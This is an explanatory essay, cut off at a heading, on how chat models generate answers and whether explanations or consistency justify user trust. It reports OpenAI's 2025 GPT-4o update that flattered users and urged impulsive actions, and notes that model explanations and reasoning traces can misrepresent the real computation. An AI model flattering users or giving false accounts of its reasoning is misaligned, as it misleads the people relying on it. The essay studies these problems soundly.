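# Transparency, interpretability and consistency of chat models as grounds for user trust

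## How a chat model produces an answer and what its user sees

A chat model is a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) that its maker has trained further to hold a conversation. In everyday use, the name also covers the product around the network, including the app, its search tool and its stored notes about the user. Familiar examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask them for facts, advice and help at work, and they answer quickly and in fluent prose, but some of the answers are wrong. The user usually cannot see how the product arrived at an answer, or tell whether a second attempt would give the same result.

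Researchers and companies have proposed two grounds for trusting chat models: explanations of their answers and consistency between those answers. Either might help users accept right answers and reject wrong ones, or might just make them more confident.

In February 2026, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The figure for 2024 was 33%, but Pew worded the question differently that year and asked only people who had heard of chatbots. The 2026 survey covered 5,119 adults, and its full report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information.

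US adults are using AI more but not trusting it more. Pollsters for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 US adults in March how much of the time they could trust AI-generated information. Only 21% answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", compared with 22% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University, 2025). Another 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". Between the two polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%.

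A third survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), seems to show the opposite. It covers nine countries, including Argentina, Japan and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway*, by the report's co-author Felix Simon (2026), reports that most users trusted the answers they got from AI. The share was 75% for factual questions, 76% for advice and 72% for news. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who was asked and what they were asked. Quinnipiac polled all adults, including people who avoid AI, and asked how often it deserves trust. The nine-country figures cover only people who had already chosen to use AI for the purpose in question. Simon also found that 64% of users cited faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, while only 21% cited more reliable information. None of these surveys checked whether the answers were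 right, so they can't show whether people who trust AI "only some of the time" trust it when it is right.

### The text that reaches the model

Suppose a parent asks the Claude app, "How much children's ibuprofen can I give my four-year-old?" The question is a small part of what the model receives. Anthropic's software precedes it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company writes. One such prompt, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), covers this case. If web search is available, the model should find the product's label, check it against an official copy and report the dose listed for the child's age and weight. If web search is off, the model should give no number from memory and should refer the parent to the dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Whether the answer contains a dose therefore depends on a setting the parent may have forgotten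 about.

A user who hasn't read the system prompt can mistake its wording for the model's own. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a sample request from its system prompt, about a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. The reply matched the prompt's sample answer almost word for word and suggested the same replacement for the hedgehog, a skateboarding axolotl. Willison could spot the match because Anthropic publishes the prompt.

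However, Anthropic does not publish the whole system prompt. When Willison asked about a rule missing from the published text, the model described further blocks of instructions for memory, past chats, web search and other features. The model's account would be weak evidence alone, but it fits Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which calls the published text the core system prompt.

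The software next adds stored notes about the parent from the product's memory. Memory is on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), and users can read and edit its contents. It leaves out health topics unless the user turns on a further setting. A kidney complaint that the parent mentioned last month may therefore never reach the model, unless a separate feature that searches past chats retrieves it. The software also adds the earlier turns of this conversation and any documents that a search has retrieved, perhaps including the ibuprofen label. In a long conversation, Anthropic may append a reminder to the parent's message, to keep the model following its instructions.

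The model that answers a query may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic redirects some Fable queries on topics such as cybersecurity to Opus 5. It says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. Users see a message when it does, according to *Behold Mythos!*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the first Fable release.

### From tokens to a probability

The software cuts the assembled text into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary that often has 100,000 entries or more. A common word like "child" is usually one token, while "ibuprofen" may take three or four. The assembled text can be long. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a limit of one million tokens, enough for several long novels.

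The network first replaces each token with a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the list at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that the numbers at "four-year-old" can reflect "ibuprofen" and the text of the label. A second operation then transforms the list at each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They are different for every text, unlike the model's parameters, which are set during training and are the same for every user.

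At the last position the network converts the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores then become probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is a setting called temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and a high one narrows them. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling.

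Suppose web search is off and only three tokens could plausibly begin the reply to the parent. "Check" would lead to advice to check the label, "How" to a question about the child's weight, and "Give" to a dose from memory, which the system prompt forbids. With invented scores of 2, 1 and 0 respectively, their probabilities are as follows.

| First token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
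|---|---|---|---|
| "Check" | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| "How" | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| "Give" | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top-scoring token has a probability of 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 66.5%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles every score before the same calculation. If a thousand parents asked the same question, about 90 would get a reply beginning with "Give" at temperature 1, and about 16 would at temperature 0.5. A temperature of zero conventionally means always taking the top-scoring token, though in practice replies can still vary.

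The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next one. Each token therefore affects the probabilities of all later ones. After "Give", for example, a number becomes a likely continuation, and the model can correct itself only by adding more text. Small uncertainties also add up. If the most probable token had a 99% chance at each of 200 steps, the chance of drawing it every time would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

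People using a chat app can rarely set the model's temperature. Developers traditionally could, but for Claude Fable 5.1, AWS accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting at all.

### Where the probabilities come from

Training sets the parameters in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the parent's message, it might produce more messages from worried parents, as on a web forum. Post-training turns it into a chat model. Developers train the network on example conversations, then reward answers that human raters or other models prefer, and reward correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model acquires its manner, its habit of following a system prompt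 and its refusals at this stage. In Quinnipiac University's 2025 release, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill warned that these systems are text generators, not search engines, and that their makers did not design them to judge whether their text is correct. This describes pretraining fairly but fits current products less well, since post-training often rewards correctness and many products can search the web. Even so, rewarding correct answers in training does not guarantee that the model's answer about ibuprofen is correct.

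Post-training has also taught current models to write a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The model samples the trace token by token, just as it samples the answer, and the trace then influences the answer. If the trace has already settled on consulting the label, the model may be nearly certain to choose "Check" over "Give". Some of the randomness in an answer therefore comes from the trace, which the user may never read.

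The trace is often longer than the answer. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says that a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In its sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, which leaves 162 for the answer. The customer pays for the reasoning tokens but cannot see them. Developers can request a reasoning summary, which is a shortened account of the trace. The guide describes GPT-5.5, and documentation from the cloud company Vercel includes the same option alongside an example for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

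OpenAI prints one such summary, for a question asking what the capital of France is. The summary is about seventy words long, is written in the first person, and includes the thought that a hint of Parisian charm might be nice. The answer is one plain sentence naming Paris. A reader learns roughly what the trace was about but cannot check what the summary left out.

Companies hide the trace by choice, not out of technical necessity. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models write their raw chain of thought to a separate channel that anyone running them can read. OpenAI says in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that the models it hosts will not offer this for now.

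### What is on the screen and what is not

The parent gets an answer, possibly with a reasoning summary and links to sources. Links only help people who open them, and few do. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, an article on another Reuters Institute survey, puts the share who regularly click through to the original sources at 4%. Some parts of the rest of the process are much more visible to the user than others.

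| Part of the process | What an ordinary user can see |
|---|---|
| Final answer | All of it |
| Retrieved documents | Usually links, when the product has searched |
| Reasoning trace | Often a summary at most |
| Stored memory | In Claude, a list in the settings that the user can edit |
| System prompt | For Claude's apps, the core text on Anthropic's website, without the blocks for particular features |
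| Probabilities of other tokens | Nothing in the chat window, though some developer interfaces return them |
| Activations | Nothing, unless the user runs a downloadable model and has the skill to record them |
| Size, design and training data | Whatever the maker discloses |

The last row is close to empty for Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic did not disclose the model's number of parameters, architecture, or training data and methods. The public seems to notice a lack of openness about AI more generally. In Quinnipiac University's 2026 poll, 76% of adults said that businesses do too little to be transparent about their use of AI.

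### Four different properties

People often use "transparent" loosely for several properties that can occur separately. In the stricter sense, transparency is how far facts about a model, its product or its maker are open to the people who depend on them. Anthropic's publication of its rule on children's medicines is an example. Interpretability is how far a person can work out which computation inside the model produced an output, and also the name of the research that attempts this. Someone could have every parameter and activation of a downloadable model, which is about as much transparency as a network allows, and still have to make sense of billions of unlabeled numbers.

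An explanation is a statement of why the model gave a particular answer. If the parent asks for one, the model will produce a fluent reply, but it generates that reply by the same sampling as any other text, and the reply may or may not accurately describe the process that produced the first answer. Output consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same or equivalent questions. An outsider can measure it without access to the model's internals because it concerns only the answers.

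A pharmacy chain's chat assistant could give the same dose however a parent phrases the question. This would be output consistency, even if the company published nothing about the model or its instructions, nobody could trace the computation, and the assistant gave no reasons. If the dose were wrong, every parent would get the same wrong dose, and a parent who asked again to check would become more confident in it.

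## What trust means here, and the arguments that rest it on explanation and consistency

A parent who becomes more confident because a chat model repeats the same wrong dose trusts the model more and is worse off. So whether explanations or consistency are good grounds for trust depends on what trust is and when it is well placed.

A widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. The paper distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other party. Trustworthiness consists of ability in a particular domain, benevolence (wanting to do the person good) and integrity (keeping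 to principles the person accepts).

A chat model can clearly have ability, but the other two are harder to apply. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that AI systems, unlike human doctors, have no goodwill towards patients, and suggests that they may be the wrong sort of thing to trust in the way people trust one another. Engineers use a narrower definition of trust that avoids this problem. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. For a chat model, this means a user's willingness to depend on an answer that could be wrong.

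Lee and See also list three kinds of information that can support such trust: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (what its designers built it for). An explanation of an answer is information about process, and consistency between answers is information about performance.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, and a person can have either without the other. A clerk on a deadline may paste in an answer she doubts. A pharmacist who trusts an assistant may still ignore it because she is surer of her own memory. The polls on trust in AI measured only the attitude.

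People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. They conclude from recent experiments that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

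Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, then measuring trust again. If trust doesn't change, something else was causing it, such as a polished interface. In a chat model, fluent prose could have the same effect. Unwarranted trust may do no harm if the model happens to be accurate, but it doesn't protect the user if the accuracy drops.

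Jacovi and colleagues add that trust always concerns a particular "contract", their word for what the user expects the model to do. A person might trust Claude to proofread a letter but not to say how much of a medicine to take. A model that meets one contract may fail another, so asking whether people trust AI in general mixes many expectations.

### Counting good and bad decisions

Suppose a chat model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One user accepts them all and so makes 80 good decisions. A second user accepts 74 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 22. She makes 90 good decisions, 74 by accepting right answers and 16 by rejecting wrong ones, so she relies on the model better than the first user even though she trusts it less.

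*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) proposes a measure that captures part of this difference. False trust is the share of the answers a user accepts that are wrong. It is 20% for the first user (20 of 100 accepted answers) and about 5% for the second (4 of 78).

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions | False trust |
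|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Accepts selectively | 74 | 4 | 90 | 5% |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | No accepted answers |

The coin-tosser has the same false trust as the user who accepts everything, because neither of them can tell right answers from wrong ones. This holds in general. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers the user accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers the user accepts, then

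$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-a)f}{ah + (1-a)f}$$

When *h* and *f* are equal, they cancel out, and false trust equals the model's error rate, 1 − *a*. It falls below 1 − *a* only if the user accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. A low figure therefore means little unless the model's accuracy is also given. For example, someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time has a false trust of 5%, even though they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

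False trust also isn't enough as a target on its own. Palod and colleagues note that a user who rejects every answer has the least false trust, and they report several other measures, including the share of all judgments that were correct. But that share can also mislead. If an explanation merely persuaded the coin-tosser to accept everything, his correct judgments would rise from 50 to 80 while his false trust stayed at 20%. A researcher who counted only correct judgments would see a large improvement, even though the user had learned nothing about which answers were wrong.

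One kind of mistake is often worse than the other, but counting decisions treats them as equally bad. A parent who rejects a correct dose has to call a pharmacist, but accepting a wrong one may harm the child. In the example, rejecting everything discards 80 right answers, and accepting everything lets in 20 wrong ones. Rejecting everything is therefore better than accepting everything if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

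The numbers above fit factual questions best, but real use involves more than accepting or rejecting a list of answers. Someone who already knew the answer and agrees with the model hasn't relied on it, so most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took the decision in steps, typically asking people for their own answer before showing them the advice. Even then, the final choice doesn't reveal whether a person weighed the advice or simply complied, as *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observes. Reliance is also hard to measure for drafts and plans, because users often keep some of the text and change the rest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests measuring how much of the model's output remains in the user's version, and notes that the results of advice may take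 days or weeks to appear.

### The argument from explanation

Many computer scientists and clinicians believe that explaining an opaque AI system is a suitable way to make people trust it and accept it as an aid to decisions. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) calls this the explainability thesis. The European Union's ethics guidelines likewise describe transparency and explainability as crucial for building and maintaining trust. Both views aim for more trust, but a user who accepts everything the system says already has that. Lee and See give designers better advice: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

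For explanations to improve reliance, four things have to hold.

1. Someone can show the user why the model gave its answer.
2. What the user sees is true of the process that produced the answer.
3. It reveals when the answer is likely to be wrong.
4. The user responds by accepting or rejecting accordingly.

The argument needs all four. Suppose the assistant tells the parent what dose to give and explains that it took the number from the product's label. If the model produced the number from memory, the explanation is false, and the parent is relying on a check that never happened. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that even a model's reasoning trace can misrepresent its computation.

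Even a true explanation may be useless, because a model that misread the label could truthfully give the same explanation as one that read it correctly. A more helpful explanation would add that the model had assumed a weight of 16 kilograms, so that a parent whose child weighs 13 kilograms could see that the dose might be too high. But she would have to notice the figure, know her child's weight and act on the mismatch, and a confidently worded paragraph of reasons might just as easily reassure her.

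Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that seeing how a model reasons creates warranted trust only if the user understands the true reasoning and can compare it with a prior idea of good reasoning on the subject. They give the example of a small decision tree. On a question that takes expert knowledge, a layperson can follow every branch without knowing whether the branches make sense. This is a serious limit for chat models, since people often ask them about subjects they don't know.

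### The argument from consistency

The case for consistency asks less of the technology, because it needs only the answers.

1. An observer can measure how consistent a model's answers are.
2. Consistent answers are likelier to be right than inconsistent ones.
3. Users can observe the consistency, or the lack of it.

The choosy user in the example could have got her result by asking each question twice, in fresh conversations, and accepting an answer only when both replies agreed. If the replies agreed on 74 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, she would end up with her 90 good decisions.

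The result depends on how consistently the model repeats its errors. Suppose it repeats 18 of its 20 wrong answers, about as consistently as its right ones, perhaps because the same mistake is common in its training text. Under the same rule, she accepts 74 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Her false trust is nearly 20%, and her good decisions fall to 76, fewer than if she had asked once and accepted every answer.

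Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that predictability is not sufficient for trusting a person, since knowing what to expect from someone can be a reason to avoid them. A manager who always punishes whoever brings bad news is perfectly predictable, and employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves. A chat model's consistency is useful to someone who doesn't know the right answer only to the extent that it correlates with correctness.

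Consistency is also hard to observe in ordinary use. A user who asks a question once sees only one answer, and asking again in the same conversation is a poor test because the first answer is now part of the text the model is continuing.

### Whether a good track record is enough

A simpler alternative to both arguments is that a good record may be enough to justify trust in a chat model. Similarly, psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials showed that it helps, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. *Designing for Complementarity* reports a medical version of this view, on which the opacity of machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that experience of a system's outward behavior is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither.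 Computational reliabilism, a philosophical position summarized in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, also bases trust in opaque algorithms on their reliability. According to the summary, however, the indicators of reliability remain unclear, and believing a result may take less evidence than acting on it.

The objection is right for some decisions. A pharmacy chain choosing between two assistants should want to know which one makes fewer mistakes across all its customers, and an explanation of any single answer would hardly help. The objection also gets stronger as models improve. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a user should reject an answer only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the odds of an error are 1 to 4, so a warning sign has to multiply those odds by more than 4 before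 the user should act on it. With a model that is right 999 times in 1,000, it has to multiply them by more than 999. Few explanations could do that, and a user who second-guessed such a model would usually make things worse.

The parent, by contrast, must decide whether to use one particular answer, and an average doesn't help her tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the 100 answers were all about doses. The software retrieved the product's label for 80 of them, and 76 of those were right. It retrieved no label for the other 20, and only 4 of those were right. A user who knows only that the model is 80% accurate can do no better than accept everything, which gives her 80 good decisions. A user who can see whether the software retrieved a label can accept the 80 answers that had one and reject the rest, which gives her 92 good decisions and a false trust of 5%.

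Jacovi and colleagues make the point with a starker case, a model that is right only half the time. They say people can still use it if an explanation shows the kinds of case in which it tends to be right. To them, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the pattern that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Lee and See call the same thing resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

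This reply supports the need for information about particular answers, but it doesn't show that the information has to be an explanation. In the example, a record broken down by whether the software had found a label was enough, and Lee and See themselves recommend showing users how past performance depends on the situation. But the more finely someone divides a record, the fewer past cases each part contains, and an unusual question may have no close precedent.

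The comparison with medicines also overstates the case for trusting chat models. A drug trial tests one compound for a stated condition, and patients then take that same compound, but a chat model takes questions on any subject, and its maker can change the model or its instructions between questions. Jacovi and colleagues say that trust based on past behavior is essentially trust in the evaluation. That trust is justified only if the test cases resemble the ones the user will bring.

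OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, show that a published record can be far from what the parent needs. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). OpenAI took anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, and measured how often a model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The gains were largest at settings where the model responds fastest and reasons least.

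This is good evidence of progress on hard cases, but users can't infer from it how often Astra is wrong. OpenAI says that it chose conversations especially prone to errors and that the rates, which it expects to be much higher than in everyday use, should not be read as production rates. Users can report only the errors they notice, so the test probably contains few of the mistakes that fool people, which are the ones a trusting user most needs to know about. If Sol was among the earlier models, the test also includes questions Sol had already failed, which would favor Astra in the comparison.

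A record's reliability also depends on whoever compiles it. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI publicly corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original runs. A user who had relied on the first scores could not have found the mistake alone.

### Users who check every answer

A different objection is that a careful user doesn't need trust, because she can check the answer. Jacovi and colleagues accept this for a user who is already sure of the answer, since she takes no risk on the model and the question of trust doesn't arise. Palod and colleagues designed their experiment around this point. They gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them couldn't solve themselves, though they could follow an explanation. People who can work out the answer may ignore the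 explanation, so studying them would reveal little about its effect.

But checking every answer defeats much of the purpose of asking. Mayer and colleagues describe trust as taking the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, and few people can verify everything a chat model tells them. Most users check some answers, so they have to choose which ones. If the choosy user checks the 22 answers she would otherwise have rejected, and her checks are sound, she is left with 4 errors, compared with 20 for the user who checks nothing. Checking all 100 would remove those 4 but require 78 more checks. Explanations and signs of inconsistency could therefore be useful even to someone who never accepts an answer because of them alone, if they help her find the answers most worth checking.

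### What shapes students' trust in ChatGPT

These arguments concern what ought to ground trust, which may differ from what does. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, and interviewed four. On a five-point scale, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 on average, against 2.85 for the rest. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less (3.06) than those who said they didn't or weren't sure (3.35). The frequent users may have learned from experience that ChatGPT deserves trust, or they may use it often because they already trusted it.

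Students who found ChatGPT more transparent or more predictable also trusted it more. But when Bouyzourn and Birch put seven perceived qualities into one statistical model, only expertise and low ethical risk clearly predicted trust. Transparency had a modest effect that could have been due to chance, and predictability had almost none. The study had 115 students and the qualities overlap, so it could easily have missed a real effect of transparency. Still, the result suggests that perceived expertise may explain much of the link between predictability and trust.

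The survey measured attitudes and did not test whether students accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. The researchers still see a sign of over-reliance in the finding that students who trusted ChatGPT to supply references, which it was known to do badly, also tended to trust it more overall. This is weak evidence, since students on average trusted it less with references than with any other task.

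The interviews reveal more about reasons. One computer science student said that more consistent answers would make ChatGPT easier to trust. He was also happy to use it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Checking takes no effort in that case, so he hardly needs to trust the answer. A humanities student said that a flawed result would lower her trust less if she understood the process behind it. That could be sensible if the process showed that the flaw was a one-off. But an explanation could also keep her trusting the model when the flaw was a good reason to stop.

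## Why it is hard to say why a chat model gave a particular answer

Explanations can help users only if someone can say why the model gave its answer. Six years before ChatGPT appeared, *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) described three reasons why people can't see how systems such as spam filters and credit scores reach their results. Companies and states keep the systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to read them, and the computation is too large and too unlike human reasoning for even experts to follow.

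A parent who asks Claude about ibuprofen faces three obstacles to learning why it gave its answer. Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude Fable 5's size or training data, and the parent probably couldn't interpret them if it did. Even Anthropic's engineers, who have all this information, would struggle to say why the model wrote one dose and not another. Publishing the information would end the secrecy, and experts can make up for the parent's lack of knowledge, but neither makes the model's computation easier to follow.

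### What companies disclose

The maker of a major model usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran before release. The card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests of safety and resistance to manipulation in great detail. OpenAI devotes one sentence to the training data, saying that the datasets were diverse and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Some companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes a rule against flattering users.

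Researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded such disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. In Stanford HAI's longer article of the same title, the researchers write that these two companies share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

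The fall overstates how much companies' habits changed. The project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney. The eleven companies other than xAI and Midjourney average about 45. The index also measures only what companies disclose, so one with an inaccurate model could still score well.

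The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some disclosure. Article 50 requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. Article 53 requires the makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chat products, to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

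Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. It applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can ask the organization to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant might learn that the employer ranked candidates with a chat model and gave the ranking great weight, but not necessarily why the model ranked her low. The parent has no claim under Article 86, because nobody made a decision about her.

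Article 53 has applied since August 2025, but makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The duty to tell people they are talking to an AI has applied since August 2026. The 2024 text set the same date for Article 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, which would probably delay the practical effect of Article 86 too.

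Nearly all of this disclosure is about a model in general, and even full disclosure would not tell the parent why one reply said 5 milliliters. But it can help her recognize which kinds of answers to doubt. If she has read Anthropic's rule against giving children's doses from memory and gets a dose without any sign of a search, she knows that something has gone wrong, even though she can't say why.

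### Reading what is public

A lack of technical knowledge can be harder to notice with a chat model than with the systems Burrell wrote about. A person whose bank turns down her loan knows she doesn't understand the scoring formula. A chat model's user can ask it why it gave an answer, and a fluent reply can keep her from noticing that she has learned nothing about the computation behind the answer.

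Experts can explain some answers that users can't. Willison could trace Claude's skateboarding axolotl to its system prompt because he knew that system prompts exist and where to find this one. In that case the cause was a sentence in English, but experts have a much harder time when the cause lies in the model's parameters.

### Why full access is not enough

A neuron in a chat model is a single position in the lists of numbers that the model computes. The model would be easier to understand if each neuron stood for one concept, because an engineer could then check whether the "ibuprofen" neuron was active. Single neurons rarely work like this, because the model needs to represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Training improves the model's predictions without requiring a separate neuron for each concept, so the model spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for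 many concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

An invented network with two neurons and three concepts shows how it can work.

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 1 | 0 |
| Body weight | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rental contracts | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the concept's entry for that neuron in the table and adds the two products. A positive total means that the concept is present. If the text mentions only ibuprofen, the total is 1 for ibuprofen and −0.5 for each of the others. If it mentions ibuprofen and body weight, the neurons' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and the totals are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the check still identifies the right concepts. If all three concepts occur together, both neurons' values are zero and the check detects none of them. Few texts discuss ibuprofen, body weight and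 rental contracts at once, so this failure is rare.

The network can use these numbers, but an engineer who sees −0.5 on neuron 1 can't tell whether it means body weight or rental contracts. Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer and can represent far more overlapping concepts. Some researchers use tools to look for the combinations of neurons that stand for a concept.

Even someone who could read every concept would still find an answer hard to explain, because many causes act together to produce it. Suppose the model gives the parent a wrong dose from memory.

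| Cause | What might have happened |
|---|---|
| Training data | The pretraining text included an outdated dosing chart |
| Reward signals | Raters preferred direct answers to cautious ones |
| System prompt | The rule against doses from memory had too little effect late in a long conversation |
| Stored memory | The notes recorded the child's weight from a year ago |
| Retrieved text | Web search was off, so no label contradicted the chart |
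| Chance | The software drew "Give", which had a probability of 9% |

There may be no sensible way to say how much each cause contributed to an answer. If the error needed both the outdated chart and the missing label, fixing either one would have prevented it, so each seems responsible for 100% of the error and the shares add up to 200%. If the model instead gets the dose right, and both the retrieved label and its training data contain the correct figure, removing either one would not change the answer, so each seems to have contributed nothing.

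Chance also limits how fully an answer can be explained. Even a perfect account of the computation would explain only why "Give" had a probability of 9%. This parent got it, when most others would not, because of a random draw.

### An update that surprised its makers

OpenAI had the parameters, training data and reward signals of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, and staff who knew how to use them. On April 24 and 25 of that year, it released an update that became notorious for sycophancy. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI published its account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

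OpenAI's post-training combines several reward signals, including some for correct answers and others for answers that users like. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

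OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results and released it. The trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers. A model that had learned to please people would do well on these whether or not it had become more useful.

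OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat unreliable or deceptive behavior as grounds for blocking a release. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance or described it properly in the release notes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name, so a user who had relied on "GPT-4o" over that period had used several different models.

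Part of the problem was inadequate testing, since a good test for sycophancy would probably have caught it without anyone understanding the model's computation. But OpenAI had full access and still failed to predict how its changes would combine. Even afterwards, it wrote only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Tracing one flattering reply to its causes would have been harder than explaining this broad change across millions of conversations.

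Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the difficulty is inherent in the technology. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that AI is "grown more than designed", because training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the resulting model, much as neuroscientists do in the brain, but they can't fully describe how the whole works.

### Why reasoning traces seemed to be a window

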